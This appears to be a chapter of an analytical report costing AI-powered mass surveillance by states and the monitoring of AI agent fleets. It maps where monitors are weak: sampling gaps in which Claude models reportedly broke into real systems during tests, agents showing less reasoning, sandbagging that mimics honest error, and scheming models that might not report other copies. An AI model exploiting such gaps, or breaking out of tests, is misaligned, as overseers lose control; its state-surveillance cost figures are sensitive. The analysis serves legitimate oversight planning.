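At current prices, a small model could check everything Americans write for one kind of content for about $17 million a year. Whether a state can afford that, or a much larger bill, depends on what the cost is compared with. An official planning a budget would start with existing security spending. Cost per person makes countries of different sizes easier to compare. Legal scholars have compared the cost with that of older methods, such as following a suspect by car. This last comparison can mislead, because monitoring can become a thousand times cheaper and still cost more than a government has.

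### Three security budgets

Congress appropriated about $106 billion for US intelligence in 2024, roughly 1.6% of federal spending. In Australia, a mid-sized state, a 2017 government review put the combined budget of the intelligence agencies at nearly A$2 billion a year. The agencies have grown since, so US$2 billion is a reasonable round figure for a rich country of 25 million people.

Poor states rarely publish such budgets, so the third one is an assumption. It is for another country of 25 million people, with a national income of $1,000 per person. The government spends a fifth of national income, or $5 billion a year. If intelligence gets 1% of that, its budget is $50 million.

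No agency would stop its other work to pay for reading. The estimates below assume that each state would spend up to 1% of its intelligence budget on it, which sets these affordability thresholds:

| | Intelligence budget | 1% of it | Per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $106 billion | about $1 billion | $3 |
| Middling state | $2 billion | $20 million | $0.80 |
| Poor state | $50 million | $500,000 | $0.02 |

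The United States can spend about 150 times as much per inhabitant as the poor state, but both pay the same price per token. The 1% is a judgement about peacetime, and a regime that fears for its survival might well spend ten times as much.

### What the Stasi needed people for

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in October 1989. That was one for every 180 inhabitants, while the Soviet KGB had one for nearly 600, according to the Bundesarchiv's book *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*. The Stasi also ran about 189,000 informers, or one for every 89 citizens according to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports the same total, from research that raised an earlier estimate of 174,000.

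To have as many full-time staff per inhabitant as the Stasi, the United States would need 1.9 million people. At $100,000 each in pay and overheads, they would cost $190 billion a year ($560 per American), nearly twice the country's whole intelligence budget. In the poor state, where an employee might cost $3,000 a year, the same staffing level would cost about $420 million a year ($17 per inhabitant), which is still eight times what the state spends on intelligence.

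Money limited surveillance even in East Germany, whose government valued it highly. The Stasi grew from about 16,000 staff in 1956, with the fastest growth between 1968 and 1982. According to the Bundesarchiv book, a crisis in the state's finances allowed only slight growth after 1983.

The staff did much more than read and listen, though. They included passport officers and even the shop assistants on the estate where the party leaders lived. The staffing figure therefore overstates the labor that went into the Stasi's reading, and reading time gives a fairer comparison. Adults read about 250 words a minute, so the 750 words a person writes in a day take three minutes to read, or 18 hours over a year. Someone working 1,800 hours a year could read everything written by about 100 people. If East Germans had written as much as people do now, the Stasi's entire staff, reading full-time, could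 have read a little more than half of it.

A human reader paid $100,000 a year costs about $1,000 per person monitored. A small model that flags one kind of content costs about five cents, 20,000 times less. In the poor state, the reader costs $30 and the model the same five cents, about 600 times less. AI is therefore a smaller change for poor states, where labour is cheap, than for rich ones, although neither could have hired enough readers. Listening takes longer than reading. A person talks for 84 minutes a day, or 511 hours a year, so a full-time listener could cover three or four people.

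### A tenfold fall in cost as a legal test

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, proposed that courts treat a steep enough fall in cost as a violation of privacy in itself. They were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS device that police had attached to a suspect's car for 28 days. All nine justices ruled that this was a search under the Constitution, and five reasoned that tracking someone for that long violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Samuel Alito argued that the greatest protections of privacy used to be "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following a car for four weeks took a large team. But he gave no figures or rule that another court could apply.

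Bankston and Soltani estimated that an FBI agent cost $50 an hour, then added up the staff costs, running costs and service fees for each way of tracking a car or phone for 28 days.

| Method | Total for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from a phone company | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

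A beeper makes a car easier to follow, but two agents still have to drive after it. With GPS, agents only have to install and remove the device, which accounts for $200 of the $240 cost. Covert pursuit therefore costs 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, which in turn costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS.

The Supreme Court had allowed police to follow beepers on public roads in the 1980s. Bankston and Soltani therefore proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs less than a tenth as much as the technique it replaces. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Any threshold between a threefold and a 300-fold drop in cost would also separate the beeper cases from *Jones*, so the cases give little reason to choose tenfold.

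The figures leave out equipment and the cost of reviewing what the trackers collect. That was reasonable in 2014, when the dispute was about collection, but language models have since cut the cost of reviewing. Replacing human readers with a small model would easily pass the tenfold test in a rich or a poor country. The test works less well when the price falls a little every month. If *g* is 5, a court would never find a tenfold fall by comparing each year's monitoring with the year before, but would always find one by comparing it with human readers. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, which is easy to identify for beepers and GPS but not for a series of slightly cheaper models.

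They also argue that any technology for mass tracking would fail their test, because the cost per target approaches zero as the number of targets grows. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* applies the same argument to the NSA. The argument holds for collection, where one tap or database covers millions of people, but not for reading, because a model has to process each person's words separately. Monitoring more people spreads the cost of an operator's engineers, but it doesn't reduce the five cents for reading each person's words.

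The National Interest also cites an estimate that NSA surveillance cost $574 per taxpayer a year, or six and a half cents an hour. For about 140 million taxpayers, that totals $80 billion. Leaked documents put the NSA's own budget at about $11 billion in 2013, so the estimate must cover most of what the United States then spent on all intelligence.

### Bostrom's $140 a year

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of monitoring everyone in the world, while arguing that civilisation might one day need to do it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless states get much better at preventing individual acts of destruction and at cooperating with each other.

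In one of his scenarios, anyone can make a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and a battery. These materials would be too common to restrict. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and didn't mind dying, there would be 8,000 such people today, and the threat of punishment would not stop them. Police would have to notice their preparations and step in.

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. He thinks it might pay for itself by reducing crime.

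The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what it costs. For 8 billion people, it comes to $1.1 trillion a year, slightly under 1% of a world output of roughly $120 trillion.

The reading alone would cost about twice that today. Suppose the tag sends one frame of 1,000 tokens every ten seconds and a continuous sound recording at 32 tokens per second, for 16 hours a day. That is 5.8 million tokens of pictures and 1.8 million of sound each day, which at $0.10 per million tokens costs $277 per person per year. The half-price bulk rate would cut this to about $140, but bulk results can take hours, and a system that has to stop a bomber needs them sooner. At a *g* of 5, the full-rate cost would fall to $140 in about five months.

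Even then, the model alone would use up the whole $140. One officer for every 1,000 people, at $100,000 a year, would add $100 per person, and the tags and the network to carry their recordings would cost extra. The AI part of the system is therefore close to Bostrom's threshold, but the whole system is not, at least at the wages of rich countries.

The main objection is that a government with such a system could use it to crush all opposition and stay in power indefinitely. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, and says he has given one reason for stronger surveillance but hasn't settled whether it would be desirable overall. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who watches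 Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He would rather map possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, and work against totalitarian movements.

A novel is weak evidence that totalitarian rule produces mass murderers, but simple arithmetic shows how much the effect would matter if it exists. If monitoring stops a share *s* of attacks and multiplies the number of would-be attackers by *k*, then

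> Attacks that succeed, relative to no monitoring = *k* × (1 − *s*)

A system that stops half of all attacks gains nothing if it doubles the number of attackers. If it stopped 99%, it would still prevent most attacks even after tripling the number of attackers. But in Bostrom's scenario, the 1% of 8,000 attackers it failed to stop would destroy 80 cities, and tripling the attackers would raise that to 240. Ćirković's objection therefore still matters even for a very good system, because Bostrom's argument depends on a nearly perfect one.

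### Every security camera in America

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of using AI to watch the cameras that Americans have already installed. One frame every ten seconds makes 3.15 million frames per camera per year. At 1,000 tokens a frame and $0.10 per million tokens, each camera costs $315 a year to watch, and 100 million cameras cost $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. This is about 30% of the US intelligence budget, so a determined government could pay it, but only by cutting a lot of other spending.

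Enough chips already exist to process the footage, which comes to 10 billion tokens a second. At the earlier estimate of 25,000 tokens a second for an H100 running a model with 8 billion parameters, about 400,000 chips could process it as it arrives, and the largest AI companies each have more than that. Patel also expects open-weight models to be good enough by 2028, so a government could do the work even if every leading AI company refused to help.

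The cost depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps Patel's values for the rest.

| Change | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $22 billion |
| Access to only 10 million cameras | $3.2 billion |
| One frame per second | $315 billion |
| One frame per minute | $5.3 billion |
| Coarse frames of 100 tokens | $3.2 billion |
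| Only the 10% of frames in which something has changed | $3.2 billion |
| Rented chips at $0.022 per million tokens | $6.9 billion |
| A 200-token description of every frame | $63 billion |

The number of cameras matters least. The research firm IHS Markit estimated that the United States had about 70 million in 2018 and expected 85 million by 2021, so Patel's 100 million is a reasonable guess for 2026.

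Access to the cameras is much less certain. Most of them belong to shops, offices and households, and many store their recordings on site. Ball notes that London is full of cameras whose recordings nobody watches, even when the victim of a bicycle theft wants them checked. Connecting the cameras would be a large project. If it cost $50 per camera, connecting 100 million would cost the government a one-time $5 billion.

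Screening could lower the cost more than any likely change in the camera count would. Many cameras spend most of the day pointed at empty corridors and parked cars, and a program that compares each frame with the last can discard the unchanged ones at almost no cost. The 10% in the table is an assumption. Rain, headlights and moving branches also change the picture, so the saving would be smaller outdoors.

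Patel's calculation leaves out the cost of output tokens, although he describes a model that takes notes on a camera feed. At GPT-6 Luna's rate of $0.50 per million output tokens, writing a 200-token description costs as much as processing the 1,000-token frame. A monitor that wrote only when it saw something notable would avoid nearly all of this cost, but it would leave no written record of the other frames to search later.

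The effects of these changes on cost also multiply when combined. With access to 10 million cameras, processing only changed frames on rented chips costs about $70 million. Processing a frame every second from all 100 million cameras, and describing each frame, costs $630 billion, 9,000 times as much. The United States could afford the first immediately but not the second.

Patel then divides the cost by ten each year and suggests that by 2030 it might be less than the cost of remodelling the White House. In late 2025, President Trump put the price of his White House ballroom at up to $400 million. The next table shows what Patel's original system would cost in March 2030, four years after he made the estimate.

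| *g* | Yearly cost in March 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10 | $3 million |
| 5 | $50 million |
| 3 | $390 million |
| 2 | $2 billion |
| 1.7 | $3.8 billion |

His comparison holds if *g* is at least 3, so it does not depend on the tenfold yearly fall he assumes. That rate is at the high end for a task as simple as identifying what is in a picture.

Other costs would keep the total from falling as far as the table suggests. If a frame is 100 kilobytes, each camera sends 315 gigabytes a year. At a rough guess of one cent per gigabyte, sending the frames from all 100 million cameras costs $315 million a year. Once the price of reading had fallen a hundredfold, sending the frames would cost as much as reading them. The operator would then save more by having a small chip in each camera discard uneventful frames than by waiting for a cheaper model.

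### Speech and text

At the same price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading everything a person says in a year, about 6.2 million tokens, costs 62 cents. For all Americans, that is about $210 million, less than 1% of Patel's bill for the cameras. Reading what they write costs under four cents per person, or $12 million in total. The monitor's instructions and verdicts raise the cost for writing to the $17 million given at the start of this section.

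For speech, the operator also pays for transcription, which is the larger expense. The host of Complex Systems, the podcast about cheap cognition, says every podcast ever recorded can now be transcribed "for approximately nothing". This is about right for podcasts. If there are 200 million episodes of 40 minutes each, the rented chip in the earlier transcription example would transcribe them all for $1.3 million. But Americans talk for about 174 billion hours a year, 1,300 times the combined length of those episodes.

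| Everything Americans say in a year | Per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcripts | $0.62 | $210 million |
| Transcribing on rented chips | $5.10 | $1.7 billion |
| Transcribing at OpenAI's lowest list price | $92 | $31 billion |

At list price, transcribing the nation's speech would cost as much as watching all its cameras. Giving the raw audio to a model would be far cheaper. At 32 tokens per second, a person's speech produces 59 million audio tokens a year, which would cost $5.90 at the text price of $0.10 per million. That is slightly more than the combined cost of transcribing the speech on rented chips and having a model read the transcript. But suppliers have usually charged more for audio tokens than for text. Models that use ten tokens per second would cut the cost to $1.80 per person if they were available at the text price.

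Phone calls are a more practical target than everything people say aloud, because no agency has microphones in every home. The dossier priced earlier assumed 15 minutes of calls a day. Since two people share each call, an agency that taps the network has to process only half of that per person. Transcribing the calls on rented chips costs 46 cents per person a year, and reading the transcripts costs another 5 cents. For the United States, the total is about $170 million a year, a tenth of the cost of processing all speech.

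The cost of monitoring speech is harder to project than the cost of monitoring text, because transcription prices may not follow the same trend. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $0.006 a minute for its speech model Whisper, and its lowest price for transcription is now half that, a decline of only about 20% a year, or a *g* of 1.2. The cost on an operator's own chips has probably fallen faster, since software for running such models has improved, but nobody seems to have measured it as carefully as the price of reading text.

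### Which thresholds states have crossed

The table below gives the date when each state's 1% would cover the cost. The first cost column applies to the two rich countries. The estimates for text, calls, speech and footage use a small model that flags one kind of content at $0.10 per million tokens, with a *g* between 2 and 5. The dossier estimate uses a frontier model, with a *g* between 3 and 10 because the price of newer abilities falls faster. The poor state has a tenth as many cameras per person as the others. The dates assume that volumes and budgets stay the same.

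| What the monitor reads | Cost per person | United States | Middling state | Poor state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $0.05 | Crossed | Crossed | 2027–2028 |
| Phone calls | $0.51 | Crossed | Crossed | 2028–2031 |
| Everything said aloud | $5.70 | 2027 | 2028–2029 | 2030–2035 |
| Footage, changed frames only | $9.30 | 2027–2028 | 2028–2030 | 2029–2032 |
| Footage, one frame every ten seconds | $93 | 2029–2031 | 2029–2033 | 2030–2035 |
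| Dossier on every person | $65 | 2028–2029 | 2028–2030 | 2030–2034 |

The United States crossed the threshold for text years ago. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at that price processing everything Americans wrote would have cost about $320 million a year. That was already less than 1% of the intelligence budget, though the model would have been a much worse monitor than today's small models. The middling state would have paid $24 million at the same price, slightly above its threshold, and crossed it when prices fell a little further.

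The poor state is very close to affording text monitoring. Its bill is $1.2 million, which the bulk rate would cut to about $600,000. With the cheapest small model, at a cent per million tokens, it could afford the reading now, if that model understands the local languages and can recognise the target. But building the system could easily cost more than the reading. If engineers and secure computers cost $1 million a year, as in the FinCEN example, that alone would be twice the state's threshold, and cheaper tokens would not help. The state would do better to buy a ready-made system from a foreign company that sells the same one to many governments.

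The dates for speech are based on transcription getting cheaper as fast as reading does. If transcription improves only as fast as hardware, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the United States crosses the threshold for all speech in late 2028 instead of 2027. The middling state crosses it in about 2032 and the poor state in the 2040s.

Spending a larger share of the budget has a similar effect to waiting a few years for prices to fall. A state that spends 10% of its intelligence budget on monitoring reaches each threshold for text, speech or footage 1.4 years sooner if *g* is 5, and 3.3 years sooner if *g* is 2. At 10%, the United States and the middling state could already afford to transcribe and read everything their people say, if they could record it.

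The other meanings of "affordable" give earlier dates. Reading text, speech and footage for every American would cost about $98 per person a year, well under Bostrom's $140. Models were already hundreds of times cheaper than human readers in 2023. These comparisons explain why some writers say mass surveillance is already affordable, but neither shows that an agency has the money in its budget.

The cost of a dossier depends most on how good the model has to be. If GPT-6 Luna could compile dossiers well enough, each would cost about $1.30 a year, including the transcription of calls. The United States could already afford one for every inhabitant, and the middling state would need about $31 million, 50% more than its threshold. If the work required a frontier model, spending up to the threshold would cover 15 million people in the United States, about 310,000 in the middling state and fewer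 than 8,000 in the poor state. Even 8,000 dossiers may be enough for a government that mainly wants to watch journalists, opposition politicians and the people they talk to.

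## When monitoring a whole AI fleet becomes affordable

A state can wait for falling prices to bring monitoring within its budget. For a company with an AI fleet, the same falls make the agents cheaper too, so what matters is its monitoring overhead:

> Monitoring overhead = tokens the monitor reads × monitor's price per token ÷ cost of running the agents

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on agents and $18 million on monitoring them. Over the next year, all prices fall fivefold and the company runs ten times as many tasks. Both bills double, to $200 million and $36 million, so monitoring still adds 18% to the cost of the agents. Growth on this scale is plausible. Traffic on Google's APIs grew about four and a half times in a year. If prices fell fourfold in that time, as typical list prices have, the total bill still rose by about an eighth.

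The two prices can also fall at different rates. If the work stays the same, the overhead then depends on their annual price factors, *g*:

> Overhead after *t* years = overhead now × (agent's *g* ÷ monitor's *g*)ᵗ

The price per token of the newest agents has fallen by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, judging by OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra now. If a monitor with today's ability remains good enough, and its price falls fivefold a year, a monitoring overhead of 18% drops to 5% in about a year. If the monitor always has to be as capable as the newest agent, its price falls no faster than the agent's, and the overhead is still 18% ten years later. The date when monitoring a whole fleet becomes affordable therefore depends on how capable the monitor has to be, which can't be worked out from a price forecast.

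### One task and three monitors

The agent from the earlier examples works for 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each one. In this example, it runs on GPT-6.2 Astra and writes 400 of those tokens itself, as reasoning and commands, while the other 600 are files and results. With caching, rereading old steps costs $1.98 over the whole task. Reading the new text costs $1.00, assuming OpenAI charges 25% extra to store it, as it does for Sol. Writing costs $1.60, for a total of $4.58.

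| Monitor | What it reads | Cost per task | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The agent's activations, as it works | $0.00003 | 0.0007% |
| Small model (GPT-6 Luna) | Each step once | $0.014 | 0.3% |
| Model as strong as the agent (GPT-6.2 Astra) | The whole record before every step | $3.03 | 66% |

The probe's overhead is the computation it adds relative to the model's own. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token, and the probe described earlier adds 377,000. The Luna and Astra monitors each read 300 tokens of instructions and write a ten-token verdict at every step. The Astra monitor can't reuse the agent's stored text because its requests begin with different instructions, so its cost includes storing its own copy.

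Monitoring the same task costs about 100,000 times as much with Astra as with the probe. If Astra also wrote 400 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, as many as the agent writes, it would cost $4.63, doubling the cost of the task. Without caching, rereading the record would cost about $41, nearly nine times as much as running the agent.

Meta's staff put 60 trillion tokens through Claude in 30 days, as many as 12 million tasks like this one would use. At the example's prices, running the agents would cost $54 million. Having Luna read each step once would cost $160,000, and having Astra reread everything before each step would cost $36 million.

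These are list prices, but a developer that runs both the agent and the monitor pays only what the computing costs. The percentage overhead is about the same in both cases if the supplier's margin is similar on the two models. The margins may differ, since OpenAI was able to cut the price of an earlier Luna by 80% overnight, so Luna's true overhead could be several times higher or lower than 0.3%. Even at five times that figure, monitoring with Luna would add less than 2% to the cost of running the agent.

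### The gap in price and ability

Cheap agents are harder to monitor affordably than expensive ones. If Luna did the example task instead of Astra, the task would cost about eight cents, and having Astra read the finished record once would cost 80 cents, ten times as much. Even having Luna read each step once would add 16% to the task's cost. An operator with millions of cheap agents therefore needs a monitor much cheaper than a frontier model, or has to monitor only part of what the agents do.

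OpenAI's choices fit this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduces a monitor that looks for agents acting outside their users' instructions. For the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI kept the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6, citing the models' weaker abilities in areas such as hacking. The cost of a strong monitor would have been a second reason, though OpenAI doesn't mention it.

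A small model can sometimes judge text as well as a large one, especially after training for that job. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reads a policy and a piece of text and uses reasoning to decide whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares it with the much larger GPT-5 on two sets of messages, using F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The small model scored 82.9% to GPT-5's 79.8% on one set and 79.9% to GPT-5's 81.0% on the other.

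*gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* is also cheap, at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens on OpenRouter. If it read each step of the example task once and wrote 200 tokens of reasoning per step, the overhead would be about 0.35%. But the two tests used chat messages, and recognising abuse in a message is easier than noticing that an agent has exceeded its instructions halfway through a long programming task.

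For that harder job, OpenAI has mostly used its strongest models. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by an OpenAI researcher on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its best model, to read 99.9% of its staff's coding-agent traffic. One reader objected that a scheming model might not report on another copy of itself. The researcher agreed that this was a concern and said that several monitors, including older models, read every run. Using several monitors costs more. If three monitors at Astra's price each read the finished record of the example task once, the overhead would be 53%.

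Older models don't necessarily save money, either. Another commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents* points out that the GPT-5 models are among OpenAI's cheapest per token, and that GPT-4 costs more. An operator could use a small model distilled from a newer one, but the commenter warns that it might inherit the larger model's misaligned tendencies. An operator that wants an independent monitor may therefore have to pay for an older, less efficient model or buy from another developer.

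### How much of the record to read

The next table shows the overhead for the example task when either model reads different amounts of the record.

| What the monitor reads | Luna | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The finished record once, at the bulk rate | 0.1% | 9% |
| The finished record once | 0.2% | 18% |
| The whole record at every tenth step | 0.4% | 26% |
| The whole record before every step | 1.4% | 66% |

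Checking at every tenth step costs much less than half as much as checking at every step. It still costs more than reading the finished record, because the monitor has to read all the new text either way and storing that text adds a surcharge.

For a 50-step task, Astra's overhead is 22% if it reads the finished record once and 57% if it rereads everything before each step. For a 200-step task, the figures are 12% and 76%. The agent also rereads its own history, so as tasks get longer, a monitor that reads the record once becomes cheaper relative to the agent, while one that rereads everything comes to cost nearly as much as the agent.

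The monitor may not need to read all of the text. OpenAI found that seriously destructive actions usually look suspicious even to a monitor that can't see the agent's reasoning. If 300 of the 400 tokens the agent writes at each step are reasoning, a monitor that skips them reads 30% less. But an agent that does poor work on purpose can look exactly like one that made an honest mistake, and its reasoning may be the only evidence of the difference. OpenAI therefore gives its monitor for Astra everything, including the reasoning, actions and results.

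Giving a monitor less text can also improve its judgement, as it often did in research cited by Pramod and colleagues. They adapt a design from that research with two requests. The first picks out relevant quotations from the record, and the second scores only those quotations. A model still has to read the whole record for the first request, which limits the saving. An operator could use Luna to pick the quotations and Astra to judge them. If the quotations came to 2% of the record, Astra would read 2,000 tokens at the end of the task, for less than two cents.

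### Checks before and after an action

A monitor can judge an action before the agent carries it out, or it can read about the action later. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report lists the first kind of defence as "blocking interventions", which include classifiers that can stop an action and AI reviews of code changes, and the second as "asynchronous monitoring".

Checking afterwards is cheaper, since the monitor can read the finished record once at the bulk rate. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitor flags suspicious transcripts and people decide which are a real concern. This helps a company learn what its agents tend to do wrong, and it limits harm that builds up slowly. But it can't undo harm that has already happened, such as an agent sending a customer's data to a stranger.

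Felicia and colleagues measured how often monitors flag an agent within three steps of its first rogue action. A monitor that judged what each step meant did this for 89% of the rogue agents it detected. Their fixed rules did it for only 23%, about the same as random flagging, because they mostly flagged harmless steps before the agent went rogue. Although the rules caught most rogue agents, they gave a useful warning for only about one in five. An operator that paid for live monitoring with these rules would get little of the benefit.

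Checking beforehand makes the agent wait:

> Added time = steps checked × seconds per check

Monitoring with a small model can add negligible delay. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that their unbuilt chip would return a safety model's verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 or 39 times faster than Nvidia's B300. A verdict on the B300 therefore takes up to about 40 milliseconds, so checking all 100 steps of the example task would add at most four seconds. A strong model that reasons for five seconds about each step would add more than eight minutes, making the task 50% longer if the agent takes ten seconds per step. How much that delay matters depends on who is waiting, and token costs don't include it.

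Operators can reduce the delay by checking only risky actions. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a feature called Auto-review uses a second model to review certain commands that would run outside the agent's restricted workspace, and blocks any that look unsafe. If only five of the 100 steps needed review, five-second checks would add 25 seconds. OpenAI also screens text answers with probes that monitor the model's activations. The system pauses an answer only if the probes suggest that harmful content is coming, and another check then decides whether to let it continue.

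The monitor can also run alongside the agent. OpenAI does this for Astra, and the monitor can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious. The agent doesn't wait for a verdict, so harm can happen before the monitor intervenes, as OpenAI warns. If the agent takes a step every ten seconds and a verdict takes 30 seconds, the agent takes three more steps before the verdict arrives. The system OpenAI described in March sent severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes, during which the same agent could take up to 180 steps.

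Pausing an agent also costs money. If the agent in the example waits more than 30 minutes at step 50 for a person's decision, its stored text expires, and the next call costs about 50 cents instead of three cents. If the monitor ends the task instead, the operator has already spent $1.79 and may have to start again. CloudZero's *GPT-6 pricing*, a guide from a company that sells cloud cost-tracking software, warns that a flagged API task can stop outright. That matters most for agents running overnight, when nobody is there to restart them.

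### What OpenAI does and what it pays

OpenAI's monitoring has grown with its agents. By March 2026, the monitor for its staff's coding agents had read tens of millions of runs in five months (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). It read them only after they had ended. By September, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools, including during training and testing.

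OpenAI then extended this monitoring to its customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, announces monitoring of all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment, "with significant compute cost". The monitor covers Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for agents. It doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

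OpenAI calls the cost "significant" but gives no figure. An overhead of 0.3% would hardly be significant, so the monitor probably does more than have a small model read each step once, though the word could also describe a small share of a very large bill. On the example's figures, a model as strong as Astra would add 18% by reading all the text once, and more if it reasoned at length. Customers aren't billed separately for this monitoring, so its cost is either included in Astra's price or comes out of OpenAI's margin. A customer that also runs its own monitor pays for both.

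An earlier disclosure, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, it added up to 19% to the computing used for everything else. The 16% is a peak, because OpenAI applies stricter policies with more computing at launch, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks. OpenAI also uses the same tool to check images and video, so the figure doesn't directly measure the cost of monitoring agents. Still, it shows that OpenAI has been willing to devote about a sixth of a launch's computing to safety checks when it considers the risk high enough.

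OpenAI has kept the costs of monitoring for biological risks down with a two-stage cascade in systems including GPT-5. Small, fast classifiers find the conversations about biology. A reasoning model then compares the answers with a detailed list of harmful kinds of help and blocks answers that are too dangerous.

This screen picks out a topic, which is easier than recognising bad intent, so it can have high recall. But the reasoning model then has to read every harmless biology conversation too. If 2% of traffic concerns biology and the reasoning model costs as much per conversation as the model it checks, the second stage adds 2% to the cost of running the service. OpenAI uses the same arrangement for Astra, where probes help with the screening.

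### Anthropic's internal agents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, explains that the company's internal use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that traditional monitoring wasn't built for. Anthropic monitored its internal coding agents, but for tests of its models, it generally had automated monitors read only a sample of transcripts afterward, though it monitored some high-risk tests live.

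In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during such tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that all of these incidents occurred in a part of Anthropic's operations where monitors read 0.2% of the activity. The commentary credits Anthropic with being open about the gaps, but points out that the company's monitoring still doesn't cover all of its agents.

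Sampling at that rate costs almost nothing. In the example, having a model as strong as the agent read 0.2% of finished records would add 0.035% in overhead. Having Luna read all of them would cost about six times as much, or 0.2% in overhead. Luna is a smaller model and might miss things that a strong one would catch, but it would have read the runs in which the incidents happened.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its high-risk tests. If a model tries to get out of its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It therefore pays for immediate checks where an agent could do serious harm within a few steps, and uses cheaper, slower checks for most other work.

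The company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for training, and some of that training was still on hold at the end of August. For a leading AI company, a few weeks without some of its training could easily cost more than the computing for the classifier. An operator that adds monitoring after its fleet has grown may also face this kind of cost, which the overhead ratio does not include.

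### When agents show less of their reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models show less of their reasoning when they solve hard problems. This makes each record slightly shorter and cheaper to monitor, but also less informative, so an operator may have to spend more to catch as much as before.

OpenAI found the same change in Astra, whose written reasoning was shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and often left out evidence that a monitor needed. Monitors generally did better when the agent reasoned longer, and much of the difference between the two models disappeared when their reasoning was equally long.

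An operator could therefore try to have the agent write more. If the agent in the example wrote 800 tokens at each step instead of 400, and kept them all in its record, the task would cost $7.37 instead of $4.58. That 61% increase doesn't include the cost of monitoring, and it would be billed as the cost of running the agent. The extra text might not help much, since Astra remained harder to monitor on some of OpenAI's tests even when it reasoned at length.

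The operator could instead use a stronger monitor that can infer more from the agent's actions. In the example, using Astra instead of Luna to read the finished record raises the overhead from 0.2% to 18%. OpenAI's tests used GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning as the monitor, so such a monitor would also write a lot of expensive output.

OpenAI is looking into monitoring an agent's activations as an alternative to reading its reasoning. If that works, a developer could make up for missing reasoning text at almost no cost per token, apart from the cost of training new probes for each model. A company that rents its agents can't attach probes to them, so it would have to pay for the stronger monitor itself or rely on the developer's monitoring.

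## False alarms and the cost of following them up

The token costs in the last two sections cover only the monitor's reading. When the monitor flags something, a person or another program must check whether the flag is right, which can cost far more than the reading.

### How many flags are correct

The answer depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false alarm rate *f*. Among *N* people, the monitor correctly flags *N* × *b* × *r* and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*, so

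> Share of flags that are correct = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a monitor reads the messages of 340 million people, and one in 100,000 of them, or 3,400 people, is planning a serious crime. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, the monitor flags 3,060 of the 3,400 and about 340,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in 112 is correct.

Better recall would hardly help, because 99% of the monitor's flags would still be wrong even if it caught all 3,400 targets. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to drop to *b* × *r*, or one false alarm per 111,000 harmless people.

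The base rate matters just as much. If an agency uses the same monitor on a group of 10,000 people in which one in 20 is a target, it gets 450 correct flags and about ten wrong ones, so 98% of the flags are correct.

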